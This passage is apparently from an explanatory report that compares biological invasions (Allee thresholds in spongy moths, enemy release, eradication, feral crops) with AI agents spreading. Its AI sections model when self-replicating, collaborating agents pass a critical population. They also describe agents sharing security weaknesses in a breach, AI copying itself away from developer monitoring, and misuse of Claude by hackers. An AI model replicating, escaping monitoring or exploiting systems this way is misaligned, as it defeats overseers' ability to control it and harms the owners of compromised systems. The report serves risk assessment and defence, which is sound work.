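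Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed the same records and found that the number of founders clearly affected establishment. After accounting for the type of bird and the location, they found that ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6. Game birds had partly hidden this effect because they were released in large numbers but established less often than other birds.

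The reanalysis is more convincing because Moulton and Cropper's own figures give a success rate of 48% for releases of more than 100 birds. Their regression on the individual releases also showed a positive effect, which they discounted. But the 2.6-fold increase is much smaller than the 11-fold increase in the experiments. One likely reason is that wild releases can fail in many ways that laboratory conditions prevent. Founder number alone explained only about an eighth of the variation in outcomes. When Blackburn and colleagues added the type of bird and the location, they could explain nearly half.

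Releases of two birds succeeded in 18 of 67 cases (27%), and releases of ten birds in only four of 17 (24%). If each bird's line failed independently with the same probability, a 27% success rate for pairs would imply a 79% rate for ten birds. Differences between release sites may explain much of the gap. If three releases in ten are in places where almost any pair would thrive, and the rest are in places where hardly any birds could live, adding a few more birds makes little difference. Failed releases of just two birds may also be especially likely to go unrecorded.

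### When each animal depends on the others

An animal's chances can depend on how many others there are, which the founder rule leaves out. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Biologists now use the term Allee effect for lower growth per individual at low population size. A weak effect only slows a small population's growth, while a strong one creates a threshold below which the population shrinks. According to *Pushed beyond the brink*, variable conditions can turn a weak effect into a strong one.

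A common equation for a strong Allee effect is:

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

N is the population size, dN/dt is its rate of change, r sets how fast the population changes, A is the Allee threshold, and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which resources stop growth. If N is below A, the first bracket is negative and the population shrinks. If N is between A and K, both brackets are positive and it grows. Above K, it shrinks back towards K. With A = 50, K = 1,000 and r = 0.1 a year, a population of 40 loses about 0.8 animals a year, while a population of 60 gains about 1.1.

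Real thresholds are less definite than the one in this equation, where a population of 49 always dies out and a population of 51 always survives. *Mazes to Study the Effects of Spatial Complexity, Predation and Population Density* describes them as probabilistic, with growth more likely above the threshold and extinction more likely below it. A large population can also die out if it outgrows its resources and crashes below the threshold, as *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* explains.

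Small populations struggle for different reasons in different species. The spruce bark beetle attacks trees in large groups to overcome their defences. US port inspectors intercepted it 286 times between 1985 and 2001, but it had not established in North America by then. Pine sawfly larvae gather in groups and regurgitate resin when disturbed, which probably deters predators better when many larvae do it together. Spongy moths mainly struggle to find mates.

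### The spongy moth in North America

In 1869 Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French lithographer living in Medford, Massachusetts, was rearing spongy moths (then called gypsy moths) under netting in his backyard when a storm tore the netting and some caterpillars escaped. *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) describes how the population established even though Trouvelot had brought over only a few egg masses and had searched for the escaped insects and destroyed those he found. The moths have since stripped the leaves from large areas of forest. More than a century after the escape, North American moths had very little genetic variation compared with those in Europe and Asia, but inbreeding doesn't seem to have held them back.

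In the strain that Trouvelot brought, the females cannot fly. They release a scent and wait for males to find them. In one experiment, researchers tied unmated females to trees for 24 hours. Nearly all of them mated where males were common, but few did where males were scarce. Mating is even less likely in a new colony because males usually emerge a few days before females, and many may wander too far away to pick up the scent. In a large population, males from elsewhere would replace them.

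A small colony can shrink even in good habitat because too few of its females find mates. If males search independently, the chance that none of them finds a particular female is about e^(−λn), where n is the number of males and λ is the chance that a given male finds her. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* uses this formula in a model of the moth. Suppose each mated female leaves two daughters that survive to adulthood. The population then replaces itself only if at least half the females mate, which requires λn to be at least 0.69. If each male has a 5% chance of finding a given female, the colony needs at least 14 males.

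People keep carrying the moth to new places by accident. In 2005, someone in Oregon bought a car on eBay that arrived from Connecticut with several egg masses on it. In Washington State, officials detected 192 possible colonies between 1974 and 1996, and 162 of them died out without treatment. Tobin and colleagues compare Washington's failure rates with those in three regions along the edge of the moth's main range. The figures show the share of colonies that failed, grouped by how many males the traps first caught.

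| Moths per trap | Washington State | Wisconsin | Illinois, Indiana and Ohio | West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 80% | 21% | 49% | 36% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 18% | 44% | 32% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 13% | 33% | 26% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 11% | 28% | 23% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 7% | 18% | 17% |

Small colonies failed most often in every region. This alone doesn't prove an Allee effect, since chance deaths would produce a similar pattern, but the experiments with tied females show that the moths have trouble finding mates when scarce. Washington is also far from the main population, so its colonies rarely get reinforcements. Along the edge of the range, arriving moths can lift a colony above its threshold. *Recent Developments in Lymantria dispar Spread* (Walter and Liebhold, 2023) cites evidence that storms helped the moth invade eastern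 Wisconsin by blowing insects across Lake Michigan.

Government programmes set more than 100,000 scented traps for gypsy moths each year, so researchers can estimate the threshold directly. In *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*, Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues used records from Virginia and West Virginia to estimate a threshold of about 17 moths per trap, below which populations were more likely to shrink than grow the following year. Populations were also more likely to shrink above about 687 moths per trap, a rough carrying capacity for a species whose numbers fluctuate widely.

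The threshold varies widely from place to place. *Spatiotemporal Variability in Allee Effects of Invading Gypsy Moth Populations* (Walter, Grayson and colleagues, 2020) estimated it for 11 regions with data from 1996 to 2016. Six regions had thresholds between about 1 and 12 moths per trap. The other five had no threshold overall, because populations tended to hold steady or grow at every density in two of them and to shrink at every density in three. The threshold varied even more between years, and every region had some years without one.

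A colony with enough moths per trap can still die out if it covers too little land. Moths at the edge wander into empty land, and a small colony has a lot of edge for its area. Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, found that most colonies needed to cover between 1 and 100 square kilometres to have an even chance of lasting until the next year.

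The Allee effect also slows the moth's spread. *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation* (Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues, 2007) found that the moth advanced more slowly in regions with higher thresholds. Johnson and colleagues found that it advances in pulses about four years apart. They think colonies beyond the edge of its range keep failing until the populations behind them grow large enough to send many moths at once. By 2009, 140 years after the escape, the moth occupied only about a third of the suitable habitat in North America.

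The threshold also makes the moth easier to control. Aircraft can scatter plastic flakes that carry an artificial version of the female's scent, which makes it hard for males to find real females. This can eradicate a sparse colony without killing any moths directly.

### A threshold for AI agents

AI agents don't need mates, but they might depend on each other in other ways. During the Hugging Face breach, agents used a message board to share discoveries about security weaknesses. Crawley and Tanaka, whose model of agents working alone appeared earlier, cite this breach as one motivation for a second model, in which agents collaborate. When agents work alone, the size of the population has no effect on whether it grows, because gains and losses rise in proportion. In the second model, all the agents work together on each attempt to add more agents:

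τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

- N is the number of active agents that can help add more. A controller and its helpers count as one agent if they act as one system.
- t is time, so dN/dt is the rate at which the number of agents changes.
- τ is the average length of an attempt to add agents.
- p(N) is the chance that an attempt by N agents succeeds.
- κ is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds for each existing agent.
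- μ is the fraction of agents that the population loses during an attempt, for example when their access expires or someone shuts them down.

With 100 agents, κ = 1, p = 0.3 and μ = 0.2, the population on average gains 30 agents and loses 20. It grows whenever p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

To work out how p depends on N, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth. The work needed to search the tree also grows exponentially with depth. If the work that the group can do is proportional to the number of agents, these assumptions together give:

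p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a tested group, p_ref is that group's chance of success, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

The population is at its threshold when p(N) = μ/κ. Solving for N gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. μ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035. The fraction in square brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives about 463 agents.

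The laboratory would see the population shrink. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, the population of 16 agents shrinks by about 10% per attempt on average. A population of 1,000 of the same agents would grow by about 2% per attempt, and one of 10,000 would grow by about 8%, even though no agent had become more capable. A test on a small group could therefore miss the danger. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

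### How much depends on the assumptions

Small changes in the inputs change the threshold a lot. If μ/κ is 0.25 instead of 0.20, the critical population rises from 463 to about 2,900. β matters just as much. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to published results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test in which AI agents try to exploit known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, these values give thresholds from about 1,800 agents down to 88. Each fit used only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test doesn't measure whether agents can add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the model is consistent with the data.

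The equation also describes the average over many possible runs, which can mislead here as it did for good and bad years. Because the agents share each attempt, either the whole group gains or none of it does. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. Just above 463 agents, about four attempts in five fail, and one success with four failures leaves only 74% of the starting population. A typical run tends to grow only when p is above about 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 agents. The average grows from a smaller starting population because a few lucky runs become very large. The gap between these two starting sizes is much smaller if each success adds less to the population. If each success adds 10% and each attempt loses 2%, a typical run tends to grow from about 615 agents.

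Once the population passes its threshold, the basic model lets it grow forever, because it holds κ and μ constant. Crawley and Tanaka state both assumptions openly and suggest letting κ and μ vary with N. If computers become scarce, each success will add fewer agents. Suppose κ falls in proportion to the share of usable servers that are already taken, so that it becomes κ(1 − N/S), where S is the number of usable servers. Growth then stops when:

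κ(1 − N/S)p(N) = μ

Since p can't exceed 1, growth must stop before N reaches S(1 − μ/κ), or 80% of the servers in the example. With 100,000 servers, the threshold rises slightly to about 480 agents, and growth stops at about 36,000. With 10,000 servers, the population shrinks at every size, because scarcity reduces the gains before collaboration has raised them enough for the population to grow.

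A larger population may also be easier to detect. Suppose the loss rate is μ(1 + N/M), so it doubles when the population reaches M agents. Growth must then stop before N reaches M(κ/μ − 1), which is 4M in the example. If M is 10,000, the population grows only between about 860 and 2,000 agents. If agents taught each other to avoid detection, losses might instead fall as the population grows, which would lower the threshold.

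Coordination problems can also limit a population's size. Crawley and Tanaka model a case where agents in large groups get in each other's way and can't avoid it by splitting up or leaving some agents idle. With their example numbers, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

With limits like these, the AI population behaves much like the one in the Allee equation, with a lower threshold and an upper size at which growth stops. A population that stops growing could still be large enough to do serious harm. But the model supports the strong claim about capable agents only if the upper size is close to the number of servers they could use. In the example with 100,000 servers, it is about a third of that number.

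### What nobody has measured

As of October 2026, nobody had published a measurement of how the chance of adding more agents changes with group size. There were also no good estimates of how many agents a success would add, how quickly a population would lose agents, or how either number would change as the population grew. The figure of 463 is therefore only an illustration, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near its threshold.

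They propose ecological red teaming, in which AI companies measure these quantities in controlled environments. They also propose population pacing, in which companies increase the number of agents gradually, estimate the critical population as they go, and stay below it. Companies would have to repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because the critical population is smaller for more capable agents.

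Measuring the benefit of collaboration could take thousands of attempts. In the example, doubling the group from 16 agents to 32 raises the chance of success only from 10% to about 12.2%. A laboratory would need roughly 3,300 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing 16 agents with 1,000 would take far fewer attempts, but the larger group might already be above its threshold, so the test's controls would have to be good enough to contain it.

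Like the spongy moth's threshold, an AI threshold might shift over time, for example when companies fix security flaws or computing prices change. An estimate could therefore go out of date even if the model stayed the same.

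## Can competitors, enemies or human control hold an invader back?

A colony that grows too large to die out by chance still has to live among the species already there. In 1958 the English zoologist Charles Elton, who wrote the first long book on invasions, argued that communities with many species are harder to invade because a newcomer is more likely to meet a competitor for its food or a predator that can eat it. Biologists call this hindrance biotic resistance. If it were strong enough, it would keep invaders out of many places that otherwise suit them.

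### Small plots and large regions

Experiments in small plots tend to support Elton's idea that diverse communities resist invasion, but surveys of large regions usually find more introduced plants where there are more native ones. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* (Bertelsmeier, Bonnamour and colleagues, 2024) attributes the regional pattern mainly to favourable climate and varied habitats, which help native and introduced plants alike.

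Suppose one plot on a dry hillside has five native species and three introduced ones, and another has eight and one. In a fertile valley nearby, one plot has 20 native species and eight introduced ones, and another has 25 and five. At each site, the plot with more native species has fewer introduced ones. But the valley has more of both than the hillside, so a survey of the whole region would seem to contradict Elton.

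Blowes (2026), in *Location‐scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis*, reanalysed 204 comparisons of native and introduced plant richness that Peng and colleagues had collected from 101 observational studies. On average, places with more native species also had more introduced ones, and the relationship was stronger when researchers counted species in larger plots. Results varied most among studies that covered the smallest total areas, so the result of a new study of a single meadow is hard to predict.

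*Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited* argues that ecologists should stop claiming that small plots with more native species have fewer introduced ones. Most of the small-scale studies that found resistance had measured how well introduced plants grew or survived, rather than how many introduced species there were. A plot with many native species could therefore contain just as many introduced species as a plot with few, even if each grew or survived less well. Some large surveys do support Elton. Beaury, Finn and colleagues (2019) analysed 24,456 observations of plant richness from seven ecological regions of the United States and found biotic resistance in ecosystems across the country.

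Native species have a fairly large effect on how well introduced plants perform. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* combines 1,468 measurements from 240 studies. On average, introduced plants did 0.77 standard deviations worse among native species, or among a greater variety of them. If performance follows a bell curve, a typical plant facing this resistance did worse than about 78% of the plants that did not face it. Results differed greatly between studies. Many of the comparisons were between plants with and without particular native neighbours, which shows that neighbours hinder introduced plants but not that diversity does.

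### Fewer invaders, but seldom none

Resident species can hold back an invading plant without keeping it out. Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, found that residents significantly reduced the establishment of individual invaders, but found little evidence that they repelled invasions completely. Residents mostly limited how abundant an invader became after it established. Resident plant-eaters did this as effectively as competing plants.

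If neighbours cut a seedling's chance of surviving from 10% to 2%, for example, 1,000 seeds produce about 20 plants instead of 100, so the invader still occupies the site but is much scarcer. This may help explain why an introduced plant can look widespread on a map but cover little of the ground.

Jeschke and colleagues, whose review of the tens rule appeared earlier, also found that only 29% of 129 published tests supported biotic resistance. However, 57 of those tests measured the number of introduced species, which fertile soil can raise along with the number of native species. Only 14 measured the share of introduced species that established. The low support is therefore better evidence against the idea that diversity limits the number of invaders than against the idea that resident species hinder each invader. Support was higher in the sea, at 55% of tests. Among birds, Redding and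 colleagues found that resident species had only a weak effect on establishment.

People can also overwhelm resistance by bringing in more individuals. Pearson distinguishes a plant that can sustain itself among its competitors from one that persists only because people keep adding seeds. Suppose each plant in an annual species produces 500 seeds, and competition leaves each seed a 1 in 1,000 chance of maturing. Each plant then leaves half a descendant on average, so the population should die out. But if gardeners accidentally add 100,000 seeds a year, 100 extra plants grow annually, and the population levels off at about 200. It looks established, but it would halve every year if the supply stopped.

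### Enemies left behind

Introduced species may have an advantage over residents if they have escaped the predators, parasites and diseases that held them back at home. Biologists call this escape enemy release. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) explain how introduced species lose their parasites. The few founders may be uninfected, or they may arrive at a stage of life, such as a seed, that doesn't carry the parasite. Some parasites need a second host that doesn't live in the new place. Others need a minimum density of hosts to keep spreading, so they can die out while the newcomer is still scarce.

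Invaders lose many of their parasites when they move to a new range. Across a wide range of animals, native populations had an average of 16 parasite species, and only three of these came along to the new range. The animals picked up about four new ones there, according to UCSB's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species*, so they had fewer than half as many as at home. Among European plants introduced to the United States, non-crop species lost 98% of their rust, smut and powdery mildew fungi, and crops lost 85%. The introduced plants lost only 45% of their viruses, perhaps because viruses are less tied to a particular host.

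*Evidence for the Vacated Niche Hypothesis in Parasites of Invasive Mammals* (Schatz and Park, 2025) gives counts of parasites, including bacteria and viruses, for five mammals that people moved to new regions.

| Mammal | Parasites at home | Carried along | Gained | Total in new range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 104 | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| Raccoon | 126 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Chamois | 58 | 13 | 9 | 22 |
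| Wild boar | 76 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Red fox | 127 | 25 | 13 | 38 |

Schatz and Park warn that these figures may overstate the benefit. Researchers have done less work on the parasites that these mammals gained, so some are probably missing from the records. The number of parasite species also doesn't measure how sick the animals are.

Torchin and Mitchell express the benefit to an introduced species as:

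R = Σ(Mₙ × Vₙ) − Σ(Mᵢ × Vᵢ)

M is the average abundance of a parasite and V is the harm it does. The first sum covers every parasite in the native range (n), and the second every parasite in the introduced range (i). Suppose a plant has ten parasites in its native range. Nine reduce its growth by one percentage point each, and the tenth reduces it by 30. If the plant leaves the nine mild ones behind, it loses 90% of its parasite species but avoids less than a quarter of the damage. In 2004, Torchin and Mitchell knew of no study that had measured every term in the equation.

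### Does losing enemies cause invasions?

Experiments can test whether losing its enemies helps an invader. Soapbush, a tropical shrub, grows only in open places in its native Costa Rica, but in Hawaii it also invades shaded forest. When researchers protected it from fungi and leaf-eating insects, it grew and survived better in Costa Rica's shaded forest, but not in the open there or in Hawaii. Its enemies seem to keep it out of the shade at home. European beachgrass has 90% fewer species of harmful root worms in California than in the Netherlands, but an experiment found that this gave it no advantage.

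Colautti and colleagues (2004) object more broadly that all introduced species lose some natural enemies, whether they become abundant or stay rare, so the loss alone can't explain why only some become invasive. It could still help explain the difference if invasive species lost more enemies, and Torchin and Mitchell report some evidence of this, though only a correlation. Among harmful European plants in the United States, those that had escaped more of their diseases appeared on more official lists of damaging weeds.

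Jeschke and colleagues found that 54% of 106 tests supported enemy release. Most of those tests measured only whether introduced species had fewer enemies or suffered less damage than a comparison group. Just 22 tested whether the species benefited from the absence of enemies, and nine compared invasive with non-invasive introduced species. The 54% figure therefore combines good evidence that introduced species lose enemies with much more limited evidence that this loss drives invasions.

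A newcomer also leaves useful partners behind. *Introduced species shed friends as well as enemies* reports that introduced plants received 2.6 times as many visits from potential pollinators in their native range as in their new one. However, a parallel study found 5.8 times as much damage from plant-eaters in the native range, so the plants seem to lose more of their enemies than of their pollinators.

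### Enemies catch up

Any advantage a species gains by leaving its enemies behind tends to shrink over time. In *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010) studied 124 European plants in North America. Plants that had arrived 400 years ago carried six times as many pathogen species as those that had arrived 40 years ago. Widespread plants and those that farmers had grown also carried more. The plants' own traits (height, leaf type and tolerance of poor conditions) had much less effect on the number of pathogens.

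Green crabs show the same pattern. Time since arrival explained 83% of the variation in the number of parasite species among introduced populations, although there were only five. Schatz and Park found that mammals tended to gain parasites related to the ones they had lost. Losing a parasite seems to leave an opening that a similar one can fill, so Schatz and Park expect the greatest benefits of enemy release to be temporary.

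*When the novelty wears off* (Dickie, Allen and Waller, 2025) cites an analysis in which the advantage lasted for as little as 50 years. Some plants are still gaining diseases after several centuries, but a few damaging diseases could remove most of the advantage long before a plant had as many as it had at home.

The return of enemies doesn't necessarily defeat an invader. Dickie and colleagues argue that many invasive plants grow fast enough to tolerate heavy damage while supporting large populations of insects and pathogens, which spread to native plants that recover more slowly. In their model, an invasive plant and a native plant don't compete for anything, and the native plant coexists with its enemies until the invader arrives. The invader then supports so many more enemies that the native plant nearly disappears. The model shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often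 it does.

Invaders can also decline after a successful invasion for reasons other than enemies. In the Netherlands, introduced plants that have been there longer are less dominant where they grow. *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time* reports an experiment that tested whether soil organisms were responsible and found no evidence that they were.

### Disturbance and spare resources

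Resident species resist invaders less when something has recently killed or weakened them. In 2000 the plant ecologists Davis, Grime and Thompson proposed that a community becomes easier to invade whenever it has unused resources. Suppose a grassland receives 100 units of water and its plants take up 95, leaving five for a newcomer. If a wet year raises the supply to 120 and the plants still take up 95, 25 units are left. If cattle eat so much grass in a normal year that the remaining plants take up only 70 units, 30 are left.

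On this account, the same meadow can resist an invader one year and be colonized by it the next. The invader's seeds also have to arrive while resources are free, so a place can have spare water for a season without gaining any new species. This would make it hard to predict whether a community will resist invasion, and it might explain some of the conflicting results about diversity.

Pearson considers it well documented that more frequent and intense disturbance helps invaders. Fires, ploughing and construction can remove competitors and enemies while freeing up resources. Jeschke and colleagues cite a study of plants that found only weak support for this idea, though they did not score it themselves. Disturbance can also remove the invader, so its effect probably depends on whether the invader recovers faster than the resident species.

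### Invaders that help other invaders

One invader can make a place easier for the next to invade, which biologists call invasional meltdown. For example, introduced animals that eat plants can help introduced plants spread. Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006), in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*, combined 63 field experiments on more than 100 introduced plant species. Native plant-eaters suppressed the introduced plants, but introduced plant-eaters increased the abundance and number of species of introduced plants. Parker and colleagues think plants are especially vulnerable to animals they did not evolve with. If so, an introduced animal would do most damage to native plants and leave more room for introduced ones.

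Introduced plants can help animals too. Bertelsmeier and colleagues identify the worldwide spread of introduced plants as a major driver of insect invasions. An insect that depends on one kind of plant can't settle on a new continent until people have introduced that plant there.

Invasional meltdown was supported by 77% of tests, the highest share among the six ideas that Jeschke and colleagues assessed. But there were only 30 tests, and support was 41 percentage points lower in the more recent half than in the earlier half. For biotic resistance, the drop was only five points. Researchers tend to notice an effect first where it is strongest, and journals may prefer positive results while an idea is new, so the true frequency of meltdown is probably below 77%.

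### Removing an invader on purpose

People can remove an invader completely, which resident species seldom do. Spatz and colleagues (2022) counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive mammals and other vertebrates from 998 islands over about a century, and reported a success rate of 88%. Eradication is easier on islands because the sea slows any return, and conservationists tend to choose islands where they expect to succeed.

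Eradication becomes much less likely as the invaded area grows. Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate. Professionals could usually clear an infestation smaller than a hectare. They cleared about a third of those between one and 100 hectares, and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Costs rose steeply with area, and the researchers thought a realistic budget was very unlikely to clear an infestation larger than 1,000 hectares.

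Eradication is difficult partly because it has to reach every individual. Killing 99.9% of 50,000 rats would leave about 50. To have a 90% chance of killing them all, a team must reduce each rat's chance of survival to about 1 in 475,000, assuming the rats survive or die independently.

On South Georgia, a large island in the South Atlantic, a team used helicopters to scatter poisoned bait in stages between 2011 and 2015. Glaciers that rats could not cross divided the island into zones, so the team could clear one zone without rats moving in from the next. Later searches found no survivors, and the organisers declared the island free of rodents in 2018. A 2011 attempt to eradicate rats from Henderson Island in the South Pacific failed. Genetic evidence suggests that only about 60 to 80 rats survived out of tens of thousands, but they bred and the population recovered.

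Where a pest can't be eradicated, biological control can sometimes keep it scarce. *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment* reports that parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside or on another insect and kill it, were more likely to establish if people released them soon after discovering the pest. One possible reason is that native enemies gradually begin to attack the pest and then compete with the parasitoids. If so, the resistance from native species that hinders invaders also hinders the species released to control them.

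### Defences and rivals in computer networks

An AI model that copied itself away from its developer's servers would leave behind the developer's monitoring and the staff who could switch it off, which resembles enemy release. It would also lose its helpers, the people who paid for its electricity and replaced its broken hardware. This is only an analogy so far because, as Sourbut notes, full escape is still hypothetical.

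Software patches are the closest match to enemies that catch up with an invader. Once defenders learn how an intruder got in, the software's maker can close that route on every machine that installs the fix. The evidence applies to AI agents as well as human hackers, because an agent can't use a flaw that no longer exists. A patch can be ready in days, whereas plants take decades or centuries to gain new diseases. However, a patch blocks only one route, and computer worms have repeatedly spread through flaws that already had patches because many owners had not installed the patches.

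Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before an intruder does. In the final of a contest that the US research agency DARPA held in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and patched 43 of them. Models have improved a great deal since then. The contest results are direct evidence that AI can strengthen defences, but they don't show whether defenders gain more than attackers, who can use similar models.

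There is good evidence that ordinary malicious programs compete with each other. Mirai, which took over large numbers of cameras and routers in 2016, shut down competing malware on the devices it infected and closed some of the routes that other malware could use to get in. This is a form of biotic resistance, although the owner's device is still infected. Similar rivalry among AI agents is mostly a prediction. Achiam, for example, thinks rogue AIs would have to compete for resources with better-aligned ones. The plant studies suggest that such competition might limit how many machines each agent held without keeping any agent out entirely.

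Elton's point about diversity applies more loosely to computer networks. An intruder that finds a flaw in one machine's software can use it on every machine running the same software, so a network with varied software might be harder to take over completely. But a varied network also has more kinds of flaws, and an intruder may need only one to get in.

Unused computers could help AI systems spread, much as spare water helps plants invade a grassland. Criminals already break into other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which shows that intruders can use computing capacity that its owners aren't watching. But large AI models need far more specialised hardware than most mining programs do, so an idle office computer would be of little use to them. Owners of expensive AI chips also have good reason to keep them busy and to notice if someone else is using them. We don't know whether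 enough suitable capacity is idle to support a self-sustaining AI population.

Malicious programs also help each other, as invasive species do. Emotet, a program that spread mainly by email, installed other criminals' software, including TrickBot, on the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, and that April they used those servers to remove it from infected computers. But TrickBot survived, and ten months after the seizure it brought Emotet back by installing it on computers that TrickBot had infected. The AI agents in the Hugging Face breach helped each other too, though they all ran on one company's models.

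Closing accounts has already stopped some misuse of AI. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude model to do much of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. Over the following ten days, it closed their accounts as it identified them. It could do this because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer can't cut off access to an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer. Defenders would have to get each hosting company to act, or find the copies one at a time.

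A takedown would then face the same problem as the operation on Henderson Island. If defenders removed 99.9% of 10,000 copies, about ten would remain. Those ten could multiply again if they worked alone. If they depended on collaborating, they would probably be below the threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's model and die out. In either case, defenders could improve their chances by closing the route the copies had used, so that survivors would have fewer machines to spread to.

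## Can organisms bred by people survive without them?

Most of the invaders described so far came from wild populations that had always fed and defended themselves. People build AI systems, pay for their electricity and decide which versions to keep, so domesticated plants and animals may be a closer comparison. A domesticated species goes feral when its descendants reproduce without human care. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 mammals and five birds that have gone feral.

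### Why pigs go feral and maize does not

Pigs eat almost anything, and a sow can breed before she is a year old and raise several piglets at a time. Goats can live on shrubs and bark, so sailors used to leave them on islands as a food supply. *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich's paper on whether AI is domesticated, notes that cats still hunt and that most of them choose their own mates. Breeding never took these abilities away, probably because farmers let the animals find much of their own food. Breeding may even have helped pigs, since genes from farm pigs seem to make nearby wild boar more fertile.

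Domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors, and most feral populations have not regained the lost brain size. Dingoes are an exception, after at least 3,000 years in the wild. Feral pigs have overrun large areas even though their brains have not returned to the ancestral size.

Sheep rarely go feral in most places. Wild sheep shed their coats, but modern wool breeds keep growing theirs until somebody shears them. In 2015, people near Canberra found a lost merino carrying more than 40 kilograms of wool. Sheep are also easy prey for dogs and coyotes. But Soay sheep, an old breed that sheds its fleece, live unmanaged on the Scottish islands of St Kilda, which have no large predators.

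Maize depends on people because its seeds stay attached to the cob inside a husk, so a fallen ear produces a clump of seedlings that choke each other. *"Born to Run"?* (Ellstrand, 2018) reviewed 14 cases of genetically engineered crops growing outside cultivation and found maize only as "volunteers", plants that come up from spilled or leftover seed and soon disappear. The crops that persisted tended to have small seeds, drop some of them before harvest, and come from species that already grew wild or feral somewhere.

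Farmers also bred rice to hold on to its seeds, but rice has repeatedly gone feral. Weedy rice again drops its seeds, which can lie dormant, and it keeps the crop's ability to thrive in a crowded field, according to *Genetic variation and possible origins of weedy rice found in California*. It can also look enough like the crop to escape weeding. *Escape to Ferality* (Kanapeckas, Vigueira and colleagues, 2016) traced California's weedy rice to the crop itself, in a region with no wild relatives to supply the missing genes. Two groups of American weedy rice regained seed dropping through changes in different parts of the genome, neither at the main gene that breeders had altered. Maize would probably need many more changes to rebuild an ear that scatters its seeds.

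### Ten years of crops in the wild

In the 1990s, critics of genetic engineering worried that modified crops would become "superweeds". The ecologist Michael Crawley and colleagues tested this in *Transgenic crops in natural habitats* (2001). They planted modified and conventional versions of oilseed rape, potatoes, maize and sugar beet in 12 British habitats and followed them for ten years. The modified rape, maize and beet could tolerate weedkillers, and the modified potatoes carried genes for insect resistance.

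No modified crop spread more or lasted longer than its conventional counterpart. All the rape, maize and beet died out within four years. Only one plot, of conventional potatoes, survived to the tenth year.

The trial is good evidence that these crops do badly among wild plants, whether or not they are genetically modified. It is weaker evidence about genetic modification, because tolerance to a weedkiller is useless where nobody sprays. Brian Johnson of English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, warned against complacency and pointed to plants that tolerate drought or pests, according to FWi's *GM superweed fears overstated* (2001). When nearly every plot fails, a trial can also miss a large improvement. If a new gene raised a plot's chance of lasting ten years from 0.1% to 1%, a trial of 50 modified plots would still have no survivors about 60% of the time.

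Genes that help a plant survive harsh conditions can also have drawbacks. Plants with an overactive CBF3 gene cope better with frost and drought but grow more slowly when conditions are good. *Influence of intergenotypic competition on multigenerational persistence of abiotic stress resistance transgenes* describes a field experiment that followed CBF3 and two other stress-tolerance genes through six generations of thale cress, in competition with ordinary plants. A field experiment over several generations is a better way to study such traits because the balance of benefits and drawbacks can change with the weather and the neighbouring plants.

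Survival also depends on the place. Modified oilseed rape, which died out in Crawley's plots, grows at more than 400 sites along transport routes in Japan, where passing vehicles keep spilling seed. It has also become a serious farm weed in parts of Canada, where its tolerance to weedkiller is very useful. Creeping bentgrass, a perennial with tiny seeds, escaped from field trials in Oregon and now grows as a weed in irrigation canals. Still, Ellstrand found that engineered genes had reached truly wild populations in only a minority of the 14 cases.

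### What would an AI model need?

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay by a biologist, says that computers must learn to replicate without any human help, and keep getting better at it, before they can take over from humans. No AI system can do this today. To do so, a system would have to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and repair all the equipment involved.

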